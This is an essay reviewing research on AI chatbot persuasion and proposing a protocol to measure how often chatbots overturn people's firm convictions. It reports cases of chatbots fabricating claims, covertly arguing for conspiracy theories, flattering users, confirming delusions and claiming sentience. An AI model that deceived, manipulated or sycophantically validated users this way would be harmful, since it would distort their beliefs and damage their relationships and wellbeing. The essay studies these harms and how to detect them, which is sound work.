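In their UK policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants hardly noticed the difference. The total number of claims predicted persuasion somewhat better than the number of accurate ones did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that adding a false claim to a conversation would make it more persuasive. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as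 with accurate ones. If people could recognize false evidence, it would persuade them less, and a reversal would be a better indicator of how honest the argument was.

People who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and its tone as more collaborative than those who heard it argue against one did, and they thought it no more biased. One reason could be that the AI was encouraging a suspicion they already had.

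Jones and colleagues found that students who later learned the right answers could tell that an assistant had often been wrong. The assistant had been instructed to mislead them, but the students thought honest mistakes were about as likely as such instructions. Asking users whether a chatbot manipulated them would therefore miss many cases, even among users who know that it gave them bad information.

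### Does the influence survive disclosure?

If a chatbot's influence depends on hiding what it is doing from people, telling them should weaken that influence. Christman's test of autonomy similarly turns on whether a person would object to how she acquired a value if she knew about it. In several recent experiments, researchers told people what the chatbot was doing before the conversation, and the results seem to conflict.

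In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, the researchers told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't told, and the difference could be due to chance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a much larger effect in politics. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points when people saw no disclosure and by 13.1 when a label said the content was AI-generated. The label follows the logic of an EU rule, in effect since August 2026, that requires chatbot providers to tell people they are interacting with AI. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group recognized that they were talking to a chatbot anyway.

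A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They found the conversation more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with less information. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they tested a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Such warnings cut persuasion by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

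The studies may conflict less than they appear to. *Just the Facts* had too few participants in each group to reliably detect a difference of less than six or seven points, so it could have missed a halving of the 10.9-point effect. However, Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate at least a 97% probability that more than half of the effect survived the announcement. The messages also differed, since telling people that an AI will try to persuade them is less alarming than showing them that it has orders to hide its purpose.

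The subject probably matters as well. Someone told that jet fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel can judge the claim without trusting the speaker's motives, at least if she can look it up. On a political question with reasonable arguments on both sides, it matters a great deal whether the speaker has left out the other side's best points. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

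Disclosure could therefore serve as a test of fairness, but only if it weakens unfair influence more than fair influence. Suppose 30 people in 1,000 reverse a firm view under each kind of influence, and disclosure cuts both figures to 15. The likelihood ratio is 1 before and after, so we can't tell from the drop which influence was fair. People who learn that a salesman works on commission also discount what he says, including the true parts. Neither political study compared an honest chatbot with a dishonest one, so we can't tell from either whether its warning made people more discerning or just more skeptical.

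More specific information seems to make people discerning. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with the most confident students, some students found out the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of students out of a correct answer, and one that had been right four times talked 38% out of theirs, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the assistant with the bad record talked 21% out of a correct answer, and the one with the good record 67%.

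Students were right to distrust an assistant that had misled them. But the assistant with the good record also argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, and its earlier honesty made that answer more persuasive. A chatbot's record of accuracy therefore can't show that a particular reversal was fair.

### Does the new belief survive correction?

Correcting a chatbot's claims after the conversation is a more direct test. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims that an AI had used to promote a theory, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, corrections again reversed the effect of promoting a theory but left the effect of debunking one in place.

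This is the best evidence so far that a measurement can separate misleading influence from sound argument when the first change of belief alone could not. The result makes sense, because a belief that depends on an invented fact should weaken when the person learns that someone invented it, while no similar discovery would undermine a belief based on good evidence.

The test may work less well on lasting reversals. The corrections came immediately, before people had come to rely on their new beliefs. Three months later, someone may have forgotten the false claim but kept the conclusion, found other reasons for it, or grown used to acting on it. If the vegetarian still eats steak after learning that the health scare was made up, she may have honest reasons of her own, or she may have rediscovered that she likes it. A correction can also be persuasive in itself, so researchers would need to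 correct an honest chatbot's minor errors in the same way and see how far people's beliefs move.

### What would make a reversal informative

An investigator who already has a reversal and a transcript could add three kinds of evidence.

Accuracy is the easiest to check, but checking claims one at a time isn't enough. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. This cut the share of false claims from 23% to 6% and reduced the average rise in belief from about 12 points to 4.6. In 15% of conversations the AI never really argued for the theory, and belief fell. In the rest, it kept 64% of its usual effect, mostly by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. An investigator would also need to check what the chatbot left out and whether its conclusion followed from its claims. For a moral conviction,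 these checks cover only the factual part of the argument.

Tactics matter most when influence works by pressure instead of false information, but they are hard to count reliably. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge more than they did with ordinary raters, though still not very closely. The results on fear and guilt also show that a tactic can be present without working.

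The third kind of evidence is whether the person still holds the new view after hidden facts are disclosed and false claims are corrected. This can show that the view depended on something false or hidden. A transcript can show that the chatbot lied, but the lie may have had nothing to do with why the person changed their mind.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the influence was undue, and a reversal alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves that estimate unchanged. If a false claim central to the argument turns up in 60% of reversals due to undue influence and 10% of those due to legitimate influence, finding one has a ratio of 6 and raises the estimate to 40%. If the person then drops the new view after a correction, which happens in 50% of the undue cases and 10% of the legitimate ones, multiplying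 by another 5 would raise it to 77%. That figure is too high, because a correction works mainly on people who believed a false claim, so the two findings overlap. Even so, nearly all of the increase comes from the evidence about how the view changed.

The reversal still matters in such a case as evidence of harm. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, so a chatbot that invents a health scare has wronged the vegetarian even if she ignores it. If she gives up her conviction because of the scare, the reversal helps show how much the lie harmed her.

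## Which harmful influence leaves firm views standing?

A chatbot could also harm the vegetarian without changing her mind about meat. It could make her views more extreme, convince her of something false on a subject she had never considered, or make decisions for her that ought to reflect her own values. Or it could weaken her conviction so gradually that no single conversation stood out. Counting reversals would miss most of this harm and might detect the gradual change only after many months.

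### Views that become more extreme

AI models often agree with users or flatter them more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot moves people's views away from the midpoint of the scale. A view that moves from 80 to 95 has not reversed and is now further from reversing.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

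In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked with the sycophantic one felt more in the right afterward, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may have arisen because the non-sycophantic chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

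The best evidence on political views comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 participants. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their opinions, one instructed to question them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

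Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The third experiment separated facts from validation. The change in views came mainly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment of the conversation came mainly from validation. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so they would be unlikely to report the sycophantic chatbots' influence as a problem.

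It is less clear that ordinary chatbots entrench people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of models without special instructions on political attitudes. In their own experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked with a chatbot before deciding.

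The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than having no conversation. Most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

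Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. That makes sense for people who have just read about an unfamiliar task and have plenty to learn. The vegetarian has probably heard most of the arguments for eating meat already, so a chatbot might offer little new information to offset its flattery. Even on an unfamiliar task, useful information doesn't always outweigh flattery. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule, and an unmodified chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one.

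A harmful AI system can look unusually safe if it entrenches people's views. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people would ordinarily abandon a firm view within three months, but only 2 in 1,000 do so if they talk every day with a chatbot that agrees with them. The excess reversal rate is then minus 3 per 1,000. Some of the people who kept their views may have missed good reasons to change them, so an unusually low rate is also worth investigating.

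### False beliefs that nobody thought to ask about

Researchers can only count a reversal if they recorded the person's view beforehand. They might ask an accountant about abortion or immigration, but they wouldn't ask how sure he is that he isn't a prophet. If a chatbot later convinces him that he is one, he has reversed a firm view, but no survey will show it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers led by a team at Anthropic used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million user conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

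Claude usually contributed to these distortions by agreeing with users rather than by inventing things. Typically, a user described a suspicion, such as that his colleagues were spying on him, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The user then asked about further suspicions.

About 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the total, showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. One group of about 50 of these included people who had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of the belief. Most of the group still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a measure based on regret would miss them, as would a count of reversals.

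The researchers found no conversations in this sample that had actually distorted a user's value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none did, because they could see only one conversation at a time. A case counted only if the user recognized that her judgment was not really her own and said so before the conversation ended. If the vegetarian came to regret eating meat three months later, she would probably tell a friend rather than go back to the old chat. The transcript might not even show that she used to be a vegetarian. Some cases do seem to exist, since the researchers report users' approval ratings for them from a separate collection of conversations.

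The most serious cases involve delusions that people develop during long periods of chatbot use. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most reported cases begin with harmless everyday use, and then the chatbot gradually affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. Common beliefs are that the user is having a spiritual awakening, that the AI is conscious, or that it returns the user's love.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports that users, relatives and friends sent to a support group. Clinicians identified probable delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Raters suspected that 44.9% of all reports described the start of a new mental illness. People chose to send in these reports and nobody verified them,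 so the reports can't show how common such delusions are or whether chatbots caused them.

Relatives and friends were 38 percentage points more likely than users to describe a loss of insight, meaning that the user could not recognize that something was wrong. Relatives may have reported more severe cases, but people in the middle of a delusion are also poor judges of whether they have one. Surveys of users alone will probably miss many of the worst cases.

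*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages collected from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories on subjects like faster-than-light travel, on which few people have a firm view for a chatbot to reverse.

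Newer models appear to do better, though a simple comparison overstates the improvement. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 such users and had various models write new replies. Delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but only 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4. The researchers chose the conversations because the original replies were harmful, so even the same model was likely to look better the second time. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behavior in only 50.3% of its new ones. The drop from about 50% to 16% is a fairer estimate of the improvement.

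Every model showed some of this behavior, and some of it became more common in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Tests that use short conversations may therefore understate the danger to people who talk with a chatbot for months.

Making chatbots truthful would help but might not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user confident of something false. In the model, requiring the chatbot to state only facts reduced the problem without eliminating it. A chatbot can still please a user by choosing which facts to mention, and in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts made political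 views more extreme.

### Letting the chatbot decide

Suppose the vegetarian's brother serves lamb at a family dinner, and she asks a chatbot what to say to him. It writes a message accusing him of years of disrespect. She sends it unchanged, and the two stop speaking. She would still rate "eating meat is wrong" at 95, but the message may not reflect how much she cares about her brother.

*Who's in Charge?* describes many conversations in which users handed over personal decisions like this, most commonly about relationships. In some, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages in full and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Other users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted Claude's answer, and some ended relationships because of it. In the most extreme cases, people asked about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

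Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or helped with, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

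Delegation is not harmful in itself. Someone who finds it hard to write a condolence letter may be grateful for help and mean every word. The researchers make a similar point about patients, who often defer to doctors on matters that affect their lives. Whether delegation does harm depends on whether the decision fits the person's own values, and rating those values before and after the conversation cannot show that.

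People can also come to rely on a chatbot without becoming more certain of their views. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral chatbot, which is a small effect. They also intended more strongly to act on the chatbot's advice, but they were no more certain of their own perspectives.

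Friends and relatives can tell someone that she is making a mistake, so people who stop asking them for advice may lose one of the best protections against a chatbot's bad judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with the sycophantic chatbot spent less time with others, although they were slightly less satisfied with that time.

### Drift in small steps

If someone's view starts at 90 and each of ten conversations lowers it by 4 points, it ends at 50. No single step is alarming, and each is smaller than the ordinary variation in survey answers. An eleventh conversation lowers the view to 46, but researchers would record a reversal only if they compared that rating with the original. The person may not notice the change, since people remember their earlier views poorly.

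This assumes that the shifts add up. The table shows what happens if part of the accumulated shift fades before the next conversation lowers the rating by another 4 points.

| Share of the shift that survives until the next conversation | Rating after ten conversations | Lowest rating it would approach |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | No limit above zero |
| 90% | 64 | 50 |
| 50% | 82 | 82 |

Most persuasive effects fade considerably. If about 40% of a shift remained after each month, roughly the first-month figure in the British political experiments, one conversation a month would never move a view from 90 to much below 83.

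But if 14% of every 4-point shift were permanent, in line with the longest follow-up, a little over 70 conversations would move a view from 90 to 50. Someone who talked with a chatbot every evening would reach that number in about ten weeks. This assumes that the seventieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely if the chatbot keeps repeating the same arguments.

The few studies of repeated conversations have found little drift. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with an AI model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated their conviction in their initial position from 1 to 100, and these ratings stayed largely stable.

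That is some evidence against drift, but the study could have missed much of it. The first rating came after the first conversation, so any change during that conversation would not appear. The chat page also offered ready-made challenges, such as asking the AI whether it was sure, which ordinary chatbots do not provide. Some people may also have changed even though the average was stable, since those who trusted AI more tended to report larger changes of opinion.

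Ibrahim and colleagues also found that effects built up little over three weeks. People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and their greater willingness to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only people's sense of being understood by the chatbot increased over time. In the eight-week field experiment, covert arguments on economic policy had hardly any effect.

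Writing assistants could influence people in smaller steps and far more often. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues described an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. Someone who uses such an assistant for every email would see its suggestions many times a day. The experiment covered only one writing session, so it can't show whether the effects accumulate.

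The clinical reports justify looking further for drift even though the averages are reassuring. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to move towards questionable convictions or delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. If 1 user in 1,000 drifted like this, a study of 770 people would probably include one at most.

### Why satisfied users are not enough

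*Who's in Charge?* suggests that developers can't rely on unhappy users to reveal the harm that a count of reversals misses. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had gone against their own values, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret.

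The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. But experiments support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

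Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so people don't want unlimited flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, so users may already be getting roughly the amount they like. A developer could therefore have few reversals to report and very satisfied users while its chatbot seriously harmed some of them.

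## How would a usable test be built, and what could it detect?

Counting reversals is most informative in an experiment, where random assignment can show how many AI caused. Researchers have used most of the necessary parts separately, but nobody appears to have combined them. The protocol below does so, with illustrative details such as the number of weeks.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Record commitments before anyone talks to the AI. Participants rate a few dozen statements from 0 to 100, add some convictions of their own, and do it all again two weeks later. They also say how certain they are of each view, how important it is to them, how far it reflects their core moral beliefs, and how long they have held it. A view is firm only if it meets the cut-off both times. The researchers pick one firm view per person at random as the target.
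2. Assign people at random to four groups for four weeks. The first group uses no AI. The second has an ordinary assistant and can use it for anything. The third talks with an open advocate, a chatbot that announces it will argue against the target view. The fourth talks with a covert advocate, which has the same goal but hides it.
3. At the end of the four weeks, ask everyone to rate their views again.
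4. Repeat the ratings after eight weeks without contact with the study's chatbots.
5. Present the best case for the view each person started with, and repeat the ratings.
6. Tell people what their chatbot was trying to do, correct any false claims it made, and ask for a final rating.

Steps 3 and 4 should also measure a behavior relevant to the target view. For example, vegetarians could choose between a voucher for a steakhouse and one for a vegetarian restaurant. Akbulut and colleagues tested more generally whether people would commit in principle to acting on their final view and whether they would put money behind it.

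Comparing the ordinary assistant with no AI shows whether everyday use makes people abandon firm views more often. Comparing the open advocate with the ordinary assistant shows the added effect of deliberate argument, and comparing the covert advocate with the open one shows the added effect of hiding the goal. If both advocates follow the same rules about accuracy, they differ only in concealment, so comparing them tests only that kind of unfairness. A fifth group could talk with a chatbot that invents evidence or exploits loneliness, but an ethics committee would be right to refuse it.

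The open advocate also helps researchers interpret step 6, because people in that group have known the chatbot's goal all along. If some of them return to their old views then, the likely cause is the corrections or answering the same question again. A larger return in the covert group would suggest that some of that group's reversals had depended on the chatbot hiding its goal. Half of the participants should do step 6 before step 5. Otherwise, a delayed effect of the counterargument could look like an effect of disclosure.

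Keeping the first group away from AI will be hard, since many volunteers already use chatbots at work. Researchers would still need to compare the groups as assigned, because people who follow the rule may differ from people who break it. If a fifth of the first group kept using AI as usual, the measured excess would be about a fifth too small.

The table lists the closest precedent for each part.

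| Part of the protocol | Closest precedent | What the precedent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 100 beforehand | Akbulut and colleagues | A second rating, and a check that views were firm |
| A group without AI for weeks | Ibrahim and colleagues | A count of reversals |
| Ordinary, open and covert chatbots | Kalla | A group without AI |
| A much later follow-up | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | A published count of individual reversals |
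| Counterargument | Broockman and Kalla | An AI persuader |
| Correction of false claims | Costello and colleagues | A delay before the correction |
| Behavior, at once and later | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Behavior that went against a conviction |

Revealing a chatbot's goal weeks after a conversation may be new. The experiments on disclosure revealed it before the conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and a compulsory quiz only after taking the last measurement.

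### What 10,000 people per group would show

Suppose that each group contains 10,000 people with a firm view, and that 3% reverse it without AI, compared with 5% of those who have the ordinary assistant. The excess reversal rate is then 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from one such study to another, is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points

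The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.5 to 2.5 points. With only 1,000 people per group, it would extend from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

In the AI group, 500 people reversed a firm view, compared with the 300 expected from the other group's rate. If the AI prevented no reversals, it caused the extra 200, or 40% of the total (31% to 48%, allowing for sampling error). If it also persuaded some people to keep views they would otherwise have reversed, it caused more than 200. But nobody could tell which of the 500 would have kept their views without the AI.

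The researchers' job would be harder than these invented rates suggest. Panel surveys suggest that only one to three people in 1,000 lastingly change a given view in three months. If AI doubled the rate from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, they would be comparing 20 lasting reversals with 40. The interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 extra reversals per 1,000, so they could tell that AI had some effect but not whether it was small or large. Twenty people missing from the follow-up could account for the whole difference.

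Even a study with four groups of 10,000 people would need about four times as many participants as all nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues combined, and would follow them for months instead of a single session.

### Why a reversal can't identify a victim

A developer might skip the experiment and flag every user who reverses a firm view. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users with firm views, 1,000 of whom are under undue influence. Half of those 1,000 reverse a firm view, as do 3% of the other users.

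| | Reversed | Did not reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under undue influence | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |
| Total | 30,470 | 969,530 | 1,000,000 |

Only 500 of the 30,470 flags are right, or 1.6%. The flags also miss the 500 people whose firm views survived the undue influence.

The example assumes that undue influence makes a reversal about 17 times as likely, which favors the method. The highest likelihood ratio estimated from the Google DeepMind flip experiments was 1.35. With that ratio, about one flag in 740 would be correct.

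Better measurement would make more of the flags correct. If researchers could exclude enough survey noise to bring the ordinary rate down to 0.2%, and still caught the same 500 people, 20% of the flags would be right. Testing a group where undue influence is more common would help even more. If all 1,000 unduly influenced people were among 20,000 users who spend hours a day with the chatbot, and the ordinary rate in that group was still 3%, 47% of the flags there would be right. That is more than enough to justify a careful look at transcripts, but much too low to justify telling someone that her new beliefs aren't her own.

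In the same example, undue influence that affected one person in 1,000 would reach about ten people in a group of 10,000 and add about five reversals to an expected 300. Chance alone would move that count by 17 or more about a third of the time. The experiment could detect a modest effect on many people, but it would probably miss a devastating effect on so few. Reports from users and their families are a more promising way to find such cases, though they can't show how common the cases are.

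### Setting a benchmark for acceptable change

If people change more with AI than without it, that is only a problem if the additional changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues faced the same difficulty with recommender systems. They compared recommenders with a feed of random items, which they used as a proxy for how someone's preferences would ideally develop if she could see everything on offer and fully control how she changed. Nobody can observe that ideal, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's choices. They also used a cruder benchmark, her initial preferences, which counts any change against the system.

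They then scored the items that simulated users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same method, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

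Without the penalty, the recommender satisfied people very well, but mostly by getting them to like things that were worthless to them by their original standards. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept people's choices valuable by all three standards.

For a chatbot, a group without AI would be a better benchmark than anything random. Researchers could also borrow the idea of judging a person's choices by the preferences she would otherwise have had. A woman who would have stayed a vegetarian without the chatbot would presumably have given steak a very low score. But that score would be just as low if the chatbot had changed her mind with accurate facts about farming, so researchers would also need a benchmark of fair persuasion, such as the deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench*.

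### What simulated users are good for

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users partly because this let them check their estimates against each user's true preferences. Anyone planning to count reversals could similarly program 1,000 of 100,000 simulated people to change their minds, add realistic survey noise, and see how many of the 1,000 their analysis finds.

Simulations can't show how often real people reverse a view. Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that could benefit from changing users' preferences, and they warn that real people are more complicated. If a language model plays a woman who has been a vegetarian for twenty years, how easily the character gives in depends on the model's training and instructions. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only when a real person changes their view, so tests with simulated users are limited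 by how realistic those users are.

Simulated users are more useful for studying the chatbot. A developer can create thousands of lonely, stubborn or confused characters and check whether the model lies to them, flatters them or discourages them from seeing their friends. This puts no real person's convictions at risk. These tests would not measure how often real people reverse their commitments, but they could reveal unfair tactics before the model is released.

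### The ethics of overturning real commitments

Each person the covert advocate wins over is someone the researchers have secretly argued out of something central to their life. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used low-stakes choices, such as between fictional supplements, as an indicator of more serious risks. A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised their work. Using low-stakes choices was sensible, but a test of reversals can't avoid the problem in the same way, because people have no deep commitment to one fictional supplement over another.

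Researchers could rule out challenging some commitments, such as staying sober, continuing to take a medicine or staying in a marriage. They could also let participants cross out any view they don't want challenged. This would be fair to participants, but the test would probably overestimate how often strongly held views reverse, because people would tend to protect the views that matter most to them and leave the more negotiable ones. Excluding people who are isolated or mentally ill would lead to an underestimate, because a manipulative chatbot is most likely to harm them.

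Consent is also difficult, because asking volunteers to agree that a chatbot might covertly argue against one of their views would warn them about it. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning about AI persuasion cut its effect by about half. All four groups would need the same warning, so the result would apply to people who had been warned.

The conflict is sharpest in the eight weeks between steps 3 and 4. To find out whether a covertly produced reversal lasts, researchers have to leave people unaware of its cause while they vote, cook and argue with their relatives based on their new view. One compromise is to correct false claims on the day of the conversation and withhold only the chatbot's goal. That would keep people from acting on the false claims, but it would also undo any reversals that depend on them before researchers could measure how long those reversals last.

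This kind of research may also harm participants who resist persuasion. Wardle and colleagues list belief reinforcement in these participants as a possible harm. Someone who spends a month resisting a chatbot could end up more rigid than before.

A smaller study with only the first two groups would avoid most of these problems, because nobody in it would be trying to change anyone's mind. It couldn't distinguish fair from unfair influence, but it could show whether an ordinary assistant makes people abandon firm views more often, which nobody yet knows.

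### A register of convictions

To count reversals, somebody has to record people's firmest beliefs and link them to their later answers. The record would consist almost entirely of data that reveal political opinions or religious and philosophical beliefs, which EU data protection law gives special protection. Combined with transcripts, it would also be very useful to a manipulator, because it would show which arguments had worked on which kinds of people.

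Wardle and colleagues point out that persuasion research already produces large collections of transcripts in which people disclose personal matters, and they call for shared rules on handling them. Removing names may not be enough, because a man who mentions his parish, his divorce and his job could be easy to recognize.

An independent research body could hold the ratings and give the developer only group totals. A stricter design would keep the ratings on each person's phone, which would compare the earlier and later answers and report only whether a reversal had occurred. The phone could also report the wrong result at random a quarter of the time, so that no single report would prove whether that person had reversed a commitment. Researchers would know the error rate and could correct the totals for it.

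The protection makes the result much less precise. In the example with 10,000 people per group, the 95% interval for the excess would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points instead of from 1.5 to 2.5. Restoring the original precision would take about 200,000 people per group. Developers of popular chatbots could recruit that many, but few universities could.

### Rewarding models that never disagree

If regulators published reversal rates, developers would want low ones, and the easiest way to get them would be to train models to agree with everyone. The chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, and moved about a quarter of believers below the midpoint of the belief scale, would look far more dangerous than one that agreed with them. Carroll and colleagues see the same danger in their cruder benchmark. A recommender that only minimized distance from people's starting preferences would act to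 keep those preferences from ever changing, which the researchers don't want.

They combined the three standards with equal weight, so that a system couldn't score well by satisfying only one. A report on a chatbot could similarly put its reversal rate next to its accuracy and its willingness to correct users who are wrong. On questions with a known answer, the report could also separate reversals toward the truth from reversals away from it. An assistant that reversed 45 false views and 5 true ones out of 1,000 would then look better than one that reversed 10 views, all of them true.

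Moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, have no answer key. For moral commitments, the best available check may be whether the chatbot presented the strongest considerations on both sides when someone asked for its help. Developers should not train on the reversal rate, because a model could learn to avoid the survey's topics without changing its behavior on other topics.

### Where the test would fit in current rules

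Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must assess under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The Act separately bans manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counts 29 signatories to the Code, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the obligations it covers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission can enforce the underlying obligations from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

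The Code defines the risk as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make high-stakes decisions. One woman's change of diet would not qualify. A chatbot that had the same effect on 100,000 people might, but only if the distortion was strategic. An assistant that weakened people's convictions by accident would be a doubtful case.

Companies that sign the Code must set measurable tiers for this risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached. An excess reversal rate could define such a tier. For example, a company could promise additional safeguards if an open advocate built on its model reversed five more of every 100 firm views than the ordinary assistant did. The European Commission also lists being hard to undo among the features that can make a risk systemic, which is a reason to measure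 how long the changes last.

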